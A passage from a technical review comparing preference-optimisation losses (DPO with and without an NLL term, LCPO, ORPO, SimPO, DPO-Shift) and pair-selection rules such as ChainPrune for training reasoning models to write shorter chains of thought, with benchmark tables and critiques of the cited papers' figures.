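|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 54.8% | 7,346 | 92.4% | 3,709 |
| Kimi-style | Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 6,296 | 90.8% | 1,891 |
| Kimi-style | DPO | 51.3% | 6,144 | 90.4% | 2,777 |
| Kimi-style | DPO with NLL | 55.8% | 6,077 | 92.8% | 2,373 |
| DAST | SimPO | 53.8% | 6,909 | 91.8% | 3,264 |
| DAST | DPO with NLL | 58.3% | 6,188 | 92.8% | 2,572 |
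| ChainPrune | DPO with NLL | 58.3% | 5,688 | 93.0% | 2,170 |

The Kimi-style rows are the cleanest test because they use identical pairs and differ only in the loss. On MATH-500, DPO alone and supervised fine-tuning alone each lowered accuracy by between 1.6 and 2 points, but combining them did not lower it. The combination also shortened correct answers by 36%, compared with 25% for DPO alone. On AIME 2024, it was 4.6 points more accurate than DPO alone, a difference of only about one and a half problems, although Pan and colleagues averaged 16 runs.

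Averaging token counts over only the correct answers penalises a model for solving harder problems, which tend to need longer answers. Even so, a model trained with the combined loss used fewer tokens on average than one trained with DPO, and it solved more problems.

The DAST rows are weaker evidence about the NLL term, because the comparison also replaces SimPO with DPO. Either change could account for the whole gain of 4.6 points on AIME 2024. The last row uses different pairs from the others, so it measures the effect of pair selection.

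### The case for leaving the term out

Hong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by comparing ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), an existing loss with an NLL term, with a version without the term, which they call Length Controlled Preference Optimization (LCPO).

Both losses score a trace by its odds. Let q(y) be the geometric mean of the trace's token probabilities, the quantity that SimPER also uses. The score is then

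s(y) = log( q(y) / (1 − q(y)) )

A trace whose tokens have a geometric mean of 50% scores zero, and the score grows without limit as q approaches 1. ORPO adds a comparison of the two scores to the NLL term:

ORPO loss = −log q(y⁺) − λ × log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) )

LCPO comes from rewriting the first part. Applying σ to the log-odds of any probability gives back that probability, so

−log q(y⁺) = −log σ( s(y⁺) − 0 )

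In this form, the NLL term is itself a Bradley–Terry comparison, between the preferred trace and an imaginary opponent whose score is always zero. The rejected trace doesn't appear in it. LCPO puts the rejected trace's score in place of the zero:

LCPO loss = −log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) )

This is just the comparison part of ORPO. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign at the front.)

Hong and colleagues argue that the NLL term keeps the preferred trace likely. They treat a comparison as settled when σ reaches about 0.993, which requires a lead of 5. If the rejected trace's score is fixed at zero, q(y⁺) itself must reach 0.993. They then apply this threshold to the probability of the whole trace, but q is an average over tokens, so the true requirement is weaker. A trace of 1,000 tokens needs a total log-likelihood of about −6.7, not −0.007. Their argument still holds after this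 correction, because the preferred trace in the worked pair had a total of −300, far below −6.7.

In ORPO, the comparison term has less effect once the preferred trace is much more likely than the rejected one, but the NLL term keeps pushing up the preferred trace's likelihood. From then on, training mostly teaches the model to reproduce the particular wording of the short traces, and less about how they differ from the long ones.

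### How LCPO differs from SimPO and DPO

In the worked pair of the previous section, the preferred trace had an average log-probability of −0.30 per token and the rejected one −0.20. Their LCPO scores are 1.05 and 1.51, which gives a loss of 0.95. If training raised the preferred trace's average to −0.05 and left the rejected trace unchanged, the LCPO loss would fall to 0.21. SimPO's loss, with β at 2 and γ at 1, would still be 1.10, and no increase in the preferred trace's likelihood alone could meet its required margin. Training can thus reach a low LCPO loss by making the preferred trace likelier, whereas meeting SimPO's margin would also require making the rejected trace less likely.

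LCPO is also less sensitive than DPO to changes that affect every token equally. If the log-likelihood of each token in both traces falls by 0.01, DPO's loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05, but LCPO's drops only from 0.95 to 0.94, so the pair continues to influence training under LCPO.

LCPO depends only on the difference between two scores, so the preferred trace can still lose likelihood if the rejected one loses more. Like SimPO's score, LCPO's score doesn't directly reward shorter traces.

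### LCPO compared with other losses

Hong and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model with six losses on the same pairs, for 50 steps each. The learning rates below are multiples of the one for DPO, and the reductions follow from the token counts:

| Loss | Learning rate | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | Reduction | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
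| None (original model) | – | 92.2% | 4,223 | – | 91.8% | 1,677 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 91.0% | 3,844 | 9.0% | 89.4% | 805 | 52.0% |
| DPO | 1 | 92.0% | 2,823 | 33.2% | 92.8% | 1,059 | 36.9% |
| SimPO | 0.1 | 91.8% | 3,750 | 11.2% | 92.9% | 1,687 | −0.6% |
| SimPER | 0.1 | 91.8% | 3,832 | 9.3% | 92.2% | 1,629 | 2.9% |
| ORPO | 1 | 91.2% | 3,137 | 25.7% | 91.4% | 988 | 41.1% |
| LCPO | 1 | 91.4% | 2,033 | 51.9% | 93.0% | 796 | 52.5% |

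The paper gives two incorrect percentages, a 9.97% reduction for supervised fine-tuning on MATH-500 and a 5.96% increase for SimPO on GSM8K.

LCPO shortened the reasoning most on both benchmarks. On MATH-500, the accuracies of the six trained models are within one percentage point, or five problems, of each other, too close to distinguish the losses. The models differ much more in reasoning length.

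SimPO and SimPER barely shortened the reasoning, but they were run at a tenth of DPO's learning rate. The optimizer, AdamW, rescales each gradient, so how far the parameters move depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps. In 50 steps, the models trained with SimPO and SimPER probably changed far less than the others. The results therefore don't show that either method is a poor way to shorten reasoning.

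The comparison between ORPO and LCPO is more informative, because both used the same learning rate and differ mainly in the NLL term. LCPO, which omits this term, reduced reasoning length on MATH-500 by twice as much as ORPO. Hong and colleagues also varied λ, the weight on ORPO's comparison part, from 0.1 to 100. As λ grew, the NLL term became relatively less important and ORPO's results approached LCPO's. The results were close once λ reached about 10.

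Changing λ had little effect on LCPO, which Hong and colleagues present as an advantage. This follows almost automatically, because LCPO's loss has only one term, so λ only rescales the whole loss, and AdamW largely cancels that rescaling. LCPO does have fewer settings to tune than ORPO or SimPO, but it still needs a suitable learning rate and stopping point.

### LCPO on a wider set of tests

Hong and colleagues also tested LCPO on three other sets of mathematics problems. Minerva-Math has 272 problems ranging from algebra to advanced proofs, AMC 2023 comes from American school competitions, and OlympiadBench comes from olympiad-level contests.

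| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters: accuracy | Reduction in tokens | 7 billion parameters: accuracy | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.0% to 83.2% | 57.7% | 92.2% to 91.4% | 51.9% |
| GSM8K | 86.3% to 85.8% | 61.5% | 91.8% to 93.0% | 52.5% |
| Minerva-Math | 26.8% to 27.2% | 64.0% | 36.8% to 39.0% | 64.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2% to 29.6% | 46.1% | 51.5% to 48.8% | 48.6% |
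| AMC 2023 | 70.6% to 70.5% | 60.4% | 88.0% to 86.9% | 55.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 44.7% to 44.8% | 58.0% | 56.8% to 56.1% | 52.0% |

The average reduction was 58.0% for the smaller model (the paper reports 57.31%) and 54.2% for the larger. Average accuracy rose by 0.1 points for the smaller model and fell by 0.3 for the larger. The larger model lost accuracy on four of the six sets, including the two competition exams, and its 2.2-point gain on Minerva-Math amounts to six problems.

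The shorter style carried over to subjects that weren't in the training data. On GPQA-Diamond, both models used less than half as many tokens and gained 4.5 and 3.5 points (3.5 points is seven questions). On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, both gained 0.6 points, while the smaller model used 52% fewer tokens and the larger used 34% fewer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the smaller model gained 0.4 points and the larger lost 1.1.

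For comparison, the paper also tests the 7-billion-parameter model released by DAST's developers, which was trained with SimPO. Its reasoning was shorter on three of the six mathematics sets and longer on the other three. The paper reports an average increase in length of 11.38%, but that figure is the sum of the six changes, and their average is an increase of 1.9%.

Hong and colleagues didn't report whether the preferred traces became more or less likely under LCPO. They measured how much the wording varied across 16 answers to each MATH-500 problem, using a score that corrects for length. The larger model's score rose from 0.0256 to 0.0312. This is mild evidence against the squeezing effect, since a model that had concentrated its probability on a few phrasings should score lower. But the score counts distinct words, and a model can vary its words while using the same method every time.

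### Why both findings can be right

Neither group tested the other's preferred loss. Hong and colleagues never added an NLL term to DPO, and Pan and colleagues never ran ORPO or LCPO. Their experiments used the same 7-billion-parameter model but differed in almost everything else:

| | Hong and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison part of the loss | Odds ratio, no reference model | DPO, with a reference model |
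| NLL term | Averaged over tokens | Summed over tokens, weight not stated |
| Training data | 400 pairs, 50 steps | Pairs drawn from 9,967 problems |
| Rejected trace | The longest, always correct | A longer one, correct or wrong |
| Length limit for training traces | About 2,300 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Answers in the token counts | All | Correct ones only |

The weight of the NLL term probably matters most. With ORPO's comparison term weighted at λ = 0.2, the NLL term starts out raising the likelihood of the preferred trace in the worked pair about twice as strongly as the comparison term. In Pang and colleagues' version of DPO, the same ratio starts at 0.02, about a hundred times lower. Raising ORPO's λ to 10 reduces the ratio to 0.04, and ORPO began to match LCPO at about that setting. The experiment therefore shows that a heavy NLL term hinders shortening and suggests that a light one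 does little harm.

It is less clear how strong the term was in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Their formula doesn't divide by the number of tokens, so with a weight of 1 the term would start out 20 times as strong as DPO's, and training would be close to supervised fine-tuning. But the combined loss gave noticeably longer and more accurate answers on MATH-500 than supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred traces, so the comparison part of the loss must still have had a real influence.

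Training length matters too. On MATH-500, supervised fine-tuning shortened answers by only 9% in Hong and colleagues' experiment, but by 41% across all answers, correct and wrong, in Pan and colleagues'. Fifty steps may be too few for imitation to have much effect on long reasoning, and a loss that depends on imitation will look weak in so short a test. Fifty steps may also be too few for likelihood displacement to do much damage. DPO reduced accuracy on MATH-500 only slightly in the short training run, so an NLL term had little lost accuracy to recover.

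The length limit may have added to this disadvantage. Hong and colleagues limited the training context to 2,300 tokens, but their preferred traces averaged 2,232. If the software cut off whatever exceeded the limit, as training software commonly does, many preferred traces lost their endings. A model can't learn when to stop by imitating a trace without its ending. With a comparison loss, it could still learn from the difference between that trace and the rejected one that repeated checking is undesirable.

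LCPO may have less need for an NLL term than DPO does. Because it averages over tokens, it gives a short preferred trace more weight than a long rejected one. In the worked pair, the preferred trace's total gradient gets about 2.8 times the weight of the rejected trace's. With the gradients from the earlier example, that would make the preferred trace more likely. But SimPO gives the short trace a similar advantage, and only 14.4% of Pan and colleagues' pairs moved as intended with SimPO.

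A direct test would be to train the same model on the same pairs with DPO and LCPO, each with and without a lightly weighted NLL term, for both 50 steps and several thousand, and to track the likelihoods of held-out traces. Until someone runs this test, a developer who uses DPO for more than a brief run has good reason to add the NLL term, with a weight chosen for the length of the traces.

### Discounting the rejected trace

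Other remedies change how the loss treats the rejected trace, or penalise a fall in the preferred trace's likelihood. Their developers tested them on chat data or on pairs of correct and wrong solutions, so their effect on reasoning length is still unknown.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected trace's log-ratio by a number f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ( β × log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − f × β × log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) )

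The loss no longer depends only on the gap. In the earlier example, three outcomes had the same DPO margin of 4. With f at 0.75 they separate:

| Outcome | Log-ratios | DPO margin | Margin with f = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | +10 and −30 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Both fall | −10 and −50 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Both rise | +50 and +10 | 4 | 4.25 |

The outcome in which both traces become less likely now has the smallest margin and the highest loss. In the gradient example, the preferred trace becomes likelier when f is below 0.8. This matches the condition for the NLL term, because dividing the weight on the rejected trace by 1.25 has the same effect on an update's direction as multiplying the weight on the preferred trace by 1.25. Later in training, DPO-Shift's updates fade as the loss falls, while the NLL term keeps moving the model towards the wording of the preferred trace.

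Discounting the rejected response usually shrinks the margin between the two responses. Yang and colleagues proved that, compared with one step of DPO, the preferred response gains likelihood in proportion to (1 − f) times the inner product of the two responses' gradients. The margin changes in proportion to (1 − f) times the difference between that inner product and the squared size of the rejected gradient. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the chat dataset UltraFeedback, this difference was negative in 81.7% of pairs. The inner product was positive in 71.4% of pairs, so discounting helps the preferred response in most pairs but hurts it in the rest.

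Yang and colleagues recommend a value of f close to 1, which keeps most of the margin, and report better results than DPO on chat tests. For pairs like the one in the gradient example, such a small discount wouldn't stop the preferred trace's likelihood from falling. A larger discount would weaken the training signal against long traces, which provides much of what the model learns about length.

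### Setting a floor under the preferred trace

DPO-Positive, a loss from 2024, leaves the rejected trace alone and subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred trace is less likely than it was under the reference model:

penalty = β × λ × max(0, log p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁺))

Oh and colleagues used a λ of 50, following the original work. With β at 0.1, a drop of 1 in the preferred trace's log-likelihood gives a penalty of 5, which more than cancels a margin of 4. In the outcome where both traces become less likely, the preferred trace's log-likelihood drops by 10, so the penalty is 50 and the margin goes from 4 to −46. When the preferred trace is at or above its starting likelihood, the penalty is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

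A floor this hard can shrink the gap between the preferred and rejected traces. While the penalty applies, the preferred gradient gets 51 times the weight of the rejected one. In the gradient example, the rejected trace would then gain more likelihood than the preferred one until the preferred trace returned to its starting likelihood. The floor also applies to each preferred trace separately, so it blocks harmless falls in likelihood, where the lost probability goes to other short correct traces.

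In Oh and colleagues' comparison, DPO-Positive averaged 60.0% over three models and two benchmarks, about a point below DPO. Nearly all of the difference came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, which scored 69.9% with DPO-Positive and 75.3% with DPO.

### Anticipating the fall

DPO and SimPER both reduce their updates as training proceeds, but only in response to changes that have already happened. By the time the weight on a rejected trace has dropped, training may have lowered the probability of calculations that the preferred trace also needs. Oh and colleagues try to apply the brake earlier. Their method, Future Policy Aware learning, estimates where the model is heading by extending the change in its logits since the start of training:

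future logits = current logits + λ × (current logits − reference logits)

The method uses this estimated model only to weight the two traces, and still updates the current model. With λ at 0.5, log-ratios grow by roughly half. With β at 0.1, a DPO margin of 2 therefore counts as about 3, which cuts the weight on the pair from 0.012 to 0.005.

Both traces stayed likelier during training as a result, and accuracy improved for each of the three losses:

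| Loss | Average accuracy | With Future Policy Aware learning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.1% | 62.3% |
| DPO with NLL | 61.3% | 63.2% |
| SimPER | 61.9% | 64.5% |

The largest gain was on MATH-500, where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model went from 67.1% to 72.8% with SimPER. The NLL term and this method act on different traces, so one can combine them, and the combination did better than either did with DPO alone (second row).

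Oh and colleagues tested whether smaller updates alone would explain the gains by lowering the learning rate over training to imitate their method's effect. This did not improve SimPER. For DPO, it did slightly better than their method on MATH-500 (66.8% against 66.5%) but worse on GSM8K. The benefit for DPO may therefore come partly from smaller updates, and lowering the learning rate is easy to try.

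The method adds almost no computation to DPO, which already runs the reference model. SimPER normally has no reference model, so adding the method requires an extra pass through one or enough memory to store its logits. The developer also has to choose λ. A value of 0.5 worked for two of the models, while the third did better with 5. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math, most of the benefit disappeared at 10. When training for shorter reasoning, limiting how much the rejected traces' likelihood falls too strictly could leave the model writing almost as much as before.

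## Choosing the preferred and the rejected trace

A model trained with a preference loss learns what counts as good reasoning from the pairs, so what it learns about brevity depends on how the pairs are built. Shih, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, showed this with a speech model of about 7 billion parameters that reasons in text before it answers aloud. They sampled several responses to each question and ranked them in two ways. Ranking by correctness alone raised accuracy on every test and slightly lengthened the delay before the model spoke. Ranking by both length and correctness cut the average delay from 51 tokens to 21, and accuracy still rose a little on all six tests. (The paper reports a reduction of about 70%, but its figures average 59%.) These delays are much shorter than reasoning traces of several thousand tokens, but the experiment separates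 the effect of the ranking rule from that of the loss.

### The early rules

Chen and colleagues, whose work on overthinking supplied the example of 2 plus 3, also tried several ways of building pairs. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger model than most in this research, answer each training problem ten times, and discarded the wrong answers. In their simplest method, they preferred the shortest remaining answer and rejected the longest. They had first tried rejecting the answer that the model gives when it always picks the most likely token, but this worked less well. The shortest answers averaged 1,051 tokens, those first rejected answers 1,435 and the longest 2,259, so the longest offered a clearer contrast with the shortest. Under DPO, however, a longer rejected trace makes likelihood displacement more likely.

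Even the shortest samples contained 2.5 complete solutions on average. Chen and colleagues therefore trimmed the samples to make better preferred traces, in three ways:

- The first-correct rule ends the trace at the first solution that reaches the right answer.
- The reflection rule also keeps the second solution that reaches it, which usually checks the first by the same method.
- The diversity rule keeps later solutions only if they use a new line of reasoning.

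They trained the model with SimPO on each kind of pair and tested it on MATH-500:

| Preferred trace | Solutions in it | Tokens in it | Accuracy after training | Tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Shortest sample | 2.5 | 1,051 | 92.4% | 1,872 |
| First-correct | 1.1 | 681 | 91.0% | 1,016 |
| Reflection | 1.9 | 879 | 92.8% | 1,331 |
| Diversity | 1.6 | 857 | 91.8% | 1,286 |

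Trimming with the reflection rule shortened answers by 45%, twice as much as choosing the shortest sample did. Chen and colleagues chose this rule because they feared that a model trained to stop at its first solution would no longer check its work. The accuracies fit that concern, but the first-correct and reflection rules differ by only nine problems out of 500. On AIME 2024, the reflection rule cut tokens by 46%, and the model solved one fewer of the 30 problems.

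The evidence for the NLL term is mixed. In the same experiments, with the shortest sample as the preferred trace, adding the term to DPO lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 94.0% to 91.6% and increased length from 1,930 to 2,016 tokens. In Pan and colleagues' experiments on a smaller model, the term had raised accuracy and shortened answers.

The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, chose pairs with a rule that also includes wrong answers. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the preferred trace is the shortest correct sample, and the rejected traces are correct samples at least 1.5 times as long and wrong samples that are longer than the preferred one. Suppose a model produces correct answers of 1,000, 1,300 and 1,600 tokens and wrong ones of 800, 1,200 and 2,500. The rule pairs the 1,000-token correct answer with the 1,600-token correct answer and the 1,200- and 2,500-token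 wrong ones. It leaves out the 1,300-token answer, which is less than 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, and the 800-token answer, which is shorter.

Leaving out short wrong answers keeps the training signal on length consistent, because no pair favours the longer trace. But training then never penalises hasty mistakes, so these pairs would not correct a model whose errors come mostly from stopping too soon.

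Hong and colleagues would drop this problem, because they used only problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts. They wanted the model to keep exploring on problems that are hard for it and to save tokens on those it has already mastered. This strict filter left them with about 800 training samples from about 22,000 generated traces.

### Fewest tokens or fewest steps

All these rules measure length in tokens. Pan and colleagues argue that this favours reasoning broken into many small fragments, which they call pseudo-conciseness. They compare two answers to 147 + 264 + 189 + 200. One uses 242 tokens in 13 steps, with lines as small as "511 + 80 = 591". The other uses 348 tokens in 6 steps, each containing several operations. The 13-step answer would be the preferred trace under the fewest-tokens rule, but they consider the 6-step answer better structured.

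The example is less persuasive on a close reading. The 6-step answer reaches the correct total, 800, in its third step and then rechecks it in the other three. Training for efficiency is supposed to remove this kind of repetition. Although the answer has few steps, it is inefficient because it uses 44% more tokens.

Pan and colleagues also found that the sampled correct trace with the fewest tokens had the fewest steps for only 33.95% of training problems. The two measures therefore differ, but less than this figure suggests. If they were unrelated, they would agree only about 6% of the time on a problem with 16 correct traces. The figure also counts near misses, such as 41 steps against 40, as disagreements.

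A stronger objection to counting tokens is that the total doesn't show where in the trace they occur. In both pairs that Pan and colleagues print in full or in part, the rejected trace gets to the key calculation sooner than the preferred one. In one pair, the preferred trace opens with thoughts on how to approach an equation, while the rejected trace starts rewriting it at once. Training on this pair makes that direct opening less likely because of what came later in the rejected trace. Trimming, as Chen and colleagues did, would have kept the opening and removed the rest.

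To see whether the rule of fewest tokens produces fragmented reasoning in practice, Pan and colleagues counted steps after training DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. The figures cover correct answers only:

| Training | AIME 2024: tokens | Steps | MATH-500: tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,346 | 253 | 3,709 | 111 |
| DPO on Kimi-style pairs | 6,144 | 306 | 2,777 | 124 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred traces | 6,296 | 199 | 1,891 | 52 |
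| ChainPrune | 5,688 | 225 | 2,170 | 62 |

After DPO on Kimi-style pairs, the model used fewer tokens but more steps, as expected from the argument. But the third row suggests a different cause, because imitating the same preferred traces reduced the number of steps to fewer than ChainPrune's. The preferred traces therefore can't have caused the model to write in fragments. The cause must be the rejected traces or the loss, and this DPO run had no NLL term, whereas ChainPrune's run did.

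The step count is a crude measure. Pan and colleagues counted a new step at every blank line, so a model could halve its steps by deleting half its blank lines, without changing a word. They acknowledge that this count can't show whether a shorter chain is still coherent. They had GPT-4o divide the traces into steps by meaning for a separate assessment of quality, but that is slower and depends on GPT-4o's judgement of what a step is. Users also pay for tokens, not steps. The step count is mainly useful as a warning that something other than redundancy has changed.

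### Building a shorter trace from several

Sampling alone is an inefficient way to find short correct traces. Pan and colleagues found that drawing hundreds of samples for a problem shortened the best one only slightly. ChainPrune therefore assembles new traces from parts of existing ones:

1. It splits each sampled trace into steps and takes the one with the fewest steps as the trunk of a tree.
2. It goes through the steps of every other trace in order. An embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a step, lets it search the tree for steps that mean nearly the same.
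3. When it finds a match, it puts the matching step into the other trace in place of the original and measures how uncertain the language model becomes about the tokens. If uncertainty rises by no more than a set amount, it accepts the match.
4. It attaches the rest of the other trace below the matched step. If no step matches, the whole trace becomes a separate branch.

Any route from the root of the tree to an answer can then be the preferred trace, even if no single sample contains the whole route.

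In the earlier problem of how much meat 24 hamburgers need, trace A might list the amounts, divide to find the meat per hamburger, check the division, multiply by 24 and state the answer, in five steps. Trace B might begin with five unproductive steps on other ideas, then divide in its sixth step, and multiply and answer in its seventh. B's sixth step matches A's second, so B's seventh step goes below A's second in the tree. The tree now contains a three-step route that is shorter than either sample: list the amounts, divide, then multiply and answer.

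The uncertainty check is needed because steps with similar wording can differ in logic. For example, "so x is 3" and "so x is −3" may have nearly identical embeddings. The check uses entropy, which is 0.33 when the model splits its probability 90% to 10% between two tokens and 0.69 when it splits them evenly. A step that doesn't fit its new context should make the later tokens harder to predict, which raises the entropy. But a model can also assign high probability to a mistake, so low entropy doesn't guarantee that the joined trace is valid.

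Joining traces also assumes that what follows a step depends mostly on that step. As evidence, Pan and colleagues show that the model's attention after such steps falls mainly on the most recent tokens. The assumption may not hold for a proof that defines a quantity early and uses it much later. A joined trace could then use a quantity it never defined and still end in the right answer.

The order of the search also matters, because the published algorithm stops searching a trace at the first accepted match. If trace B had also begun by listing the amounts, its first step would have matched A's first step. All of B's remaining steps would have gone below that point, and the short route would never have appeared. This could happen often, since many traces open by restating the problem.

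ChainPrune then selects one of the correct traces. Pan and colleagues say that one trace dominates another if it has both fewer tokens and fewer steps. If a single trace has the fewest of both, ChainPrune selects it. Otherwise, it selects the trace with the fewest tokens among those that no other trace dominates.

Written this way, the rule always selects the trace with the fewest tokens (ties aside). Nothing can dominate that trace, because nothing has fewer tokens, so it wins in both cases. The paper also gives a formula for the choice, which minimises

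score = √(tokens² + steps²)

Traces have far more tokens than steps, so the number of steps barely affects the score. The two answers to the addition problem score 242.3 and 348.1. ChainPrune's rule would therefore select the 13-step answer that Pan and colleagues use to illustrate the problem as the preferred trace, unless merging had produced one with a better score.

The number of steps does affect which traces ChainPrune rejects. It rejects a correct trace only if the trace has at least five more steps than the preferred one and 1.5 times as many tokens. If the 6-step answer to the addition problem had been slightly longer, at 363 tokens, the Kimi-style rule would have rejected it in favour of the 13-step answer, but ChainPrune would not have. The new rule therefore avoids rejecting compact traces, though it doesn't prefer them.

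With the same loss, including the NLL term, training on ChainPrune's pairs produced correct answers 9% shorter on MATH-500 and 6% shorter on AIME 2024 than training on Kimi-style pairs. Accuracy was about the same on MATH-500 and 2.5 points higher on AIME 2024, a difference of less than one problem. The gain could come from merging or from the stricter rejection rule, since the comparison changes both.

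### How short the preferred trace should be

Pan and colleagues also varied the length of the preferred trace while keeping the rest of the method. They used the shortest trace for each problem, the fifth-shortest or the tenth-shortest. (They label the last of these "longest", although they sampled 16 traces per problem.)

| Preferred trace | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens |
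|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% | 7,346 | 92.4% | 3,709 |
| Tenth-shortest | 56.7% | 6,576 | 92.6% | 2,427 |
| Fifth-shortest | 58.3% | 6,471 | 92.0% | 2,376 |
| Shortest | 58.3% | 5,688 | 93.0% | 2,170 |

Shorter preferred traces led to shorter answers, with no apparent loss of accuracy. The same order held on two other sets of competition problems. The fifth- and tenth-shortest traces gave almost the same result, while the shortest gave a clearly different one, although Pan and colleagues call the relationship linear.

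The tenth-shortest trace did surprisingly well, achieving 83% of the shortest trace's reduction on MATH-500 and 46% on AIME 2024. So for easier problems, most of the benefit didn't depend on finding an unusually short example. That benefit may have come from the rejected traces, which taught the model what to avoid, or from the NLL term, which trained it to imitate correct traces that were shorter than its usual answers.

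These results do not establish how much the preferred trace can be shortened. Of the rules Chen and colleagues compared, the first-correct rule shortened it the most and had the lowest accuracy. Methods such as DAST give harder problems a larger length budget instead of applying one rule to all problems.

### Preferring the longer trace

Some developers instead train the model to prefer the longer trace. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) do this in *Thinking Preference Optimization* and report that accuracy improves. They take the long traces from DeepSeek-R1 and the short, rejected ones from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that doesn't write extended reasoning. In about 8,000 of their 10,000 pairs, the two traces reach the same answer. They train with DPO on models that have already learned to reason by imitating R1's traces.

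They tested three such models, each with 7 billion parameters. The averages below cover five sets of problems, four in mathematics and one in science:

| Starting model | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Tokens on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on R1's traces | 55.3% to 57.4% | 20.0% to 26.7% | 82.8% to 83.4% | 5,603 to 7,568 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 55.8% to 58.3% | 20.0% to 23.3% | 84.0% to 82.8% | 5,696 to 6,404 |
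| DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model | 67.4% to 66.0% | 56.7% to 43.3% | 87.4% to 91.2% | 2,577 to 3,021 |

The paper's main claim is that the first model's accuracy increased by 8.6%. This is the average of the relative gains on the five tests, and most of it comes from two more correct answers on AIME. Average accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points.

The result for DeepSeek's model is the most relevant here, because Hong and colleagues and Pan and colleagues trained the same model to write less. Differences in how the groups ran MATH-500 probably explain part of the 3.8-point gain that Yang and colleagues emphasise on that test. The untrained model scored 92.2% and 92.4% in the other two groups' experiments, which is higher than the 91.2% it reached after Yang and colleagues trained it. After that training, the model also solved four fewer problems on AIME 2024, and its average accuracy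 fell.

Differences between the starting models may explain the opposite findings. Longer reasoning should help a model that stops too early, while shorter reasoning should help one that overthinks. Yang and colleagues found small gains even for a model fine-tuned only on short solutions, whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 57.8% to 59.0%. The fall in DeepSeek's average also fits this explanation. The other two models fit it less well, since they already wrote more than 5,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and still improved overall when they wrote more.

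The source of the traces is probably more important. In Yang and colleagues' pairs, the long trace comes from R1, a much stronger model, so the loss rewards both length and reasoning like R1's. Pairs built to shorten reasoning usually take both traces from the model being trained, which removes most differences other than length. The two kinds of experiment therefore don't contradict each other. A fair test of the reversed preference would use long and short correct traces from R1 alone.

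Another of their experiments suggests that length wasn't the main source of the gains. They trained Bespoke-Stratos-7B on three sets of 1,000 pairs, with average length gaps of 621, 1,525 and 4,758 tokens. The smallest gap gave the best average accuracy, 58.2%, compared with 55.2% and 55.7% for the larger gaps. Nearly all of this advantage came from AIME, where the scores differ by three or four problems. Still, if length had produced the gains, the largest gap should have done best.

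### Whose traces to use

Sampling both traces from the model being trained has practical advantages for shortening its reasoning. The model already writes the preferred trace occasionally, so training only has to make such traces more common. Both traces also share a style, whereas if they come from different models, the loss can fall because the trained model has learned to recognise one model's phrasing. The drawback is that the preferred trace can't be better than the model's own best sample, unless it is made by trimming or merging samples.

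*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied what a model can gain from another model's traces by training Nemotron-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, on mathematics pairs from various sources. One test used traces from s1-7B as preferred and traces from its smaller relative s1-3B as rejected, without checking the answers. DPO on these pairs improved Nemotron-8B about as much as DPO on R1's traces sorted into correct and incorrect, while supervised fine-tuning on s1-7B's traces made it worse. Imitation copies a weak model's faults along with its strengths, but a preference loss can learn from the difference between two weak models.

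They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected traces and took the preferred ones from increasingly capable models, up to 49 billion parameters. Accuracy on mathematics barely changed, but accuracy on science and programming, which weren't in the training data, rose steadily. A judge model rated the traces from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The gap in ratings between preferred and rejected traces grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points for step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before). It grew less, from 0.53 to 1.34 points, for the share of a trace that is relevant to the problem, which is the quality closest to brevity.

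The correctness of the traces had only a small effect on accuracy in experiments by Lee and colleagues. They built four sets of pairs from the same 3,500 problems, one for each combination of correct and incorrect traces. Nemotron-8B averaged about 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards, depending on the set. Preferring correct traces over incorrect ones worked best, but accuracy rose even when the preferred trace was wrong and the rejected one was right.

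If training on pairs with the answers the wrong way round can add 0.8 points or more, a gain of that size after training on short traces doesn't show that brevity improved the reasoning. A useful control would be to train again with the preferred and rejected traces swapped, or with the labels assigned at random.

Lee and colleagues also ranked the pairs by the gap in each of the five qualities and trained on only the top of each ranking. On hard mathematics problems, training on 5,000 pairs scored within 0.65 points of training on all 16,500. Ranking by step coherence gave the most consistent results, though the differences between the qualities were small. They measured accuracy and didn't try to shorten the reasoning, but their ranking could complement a length rule. Among correct samples of similar length, a developer could prefer the one with the most coherent steps. A judge model would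 have to read every candidate, which takes far more compute than counting tokens.

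## Matching the length of reasoning to the difficulty of the problem

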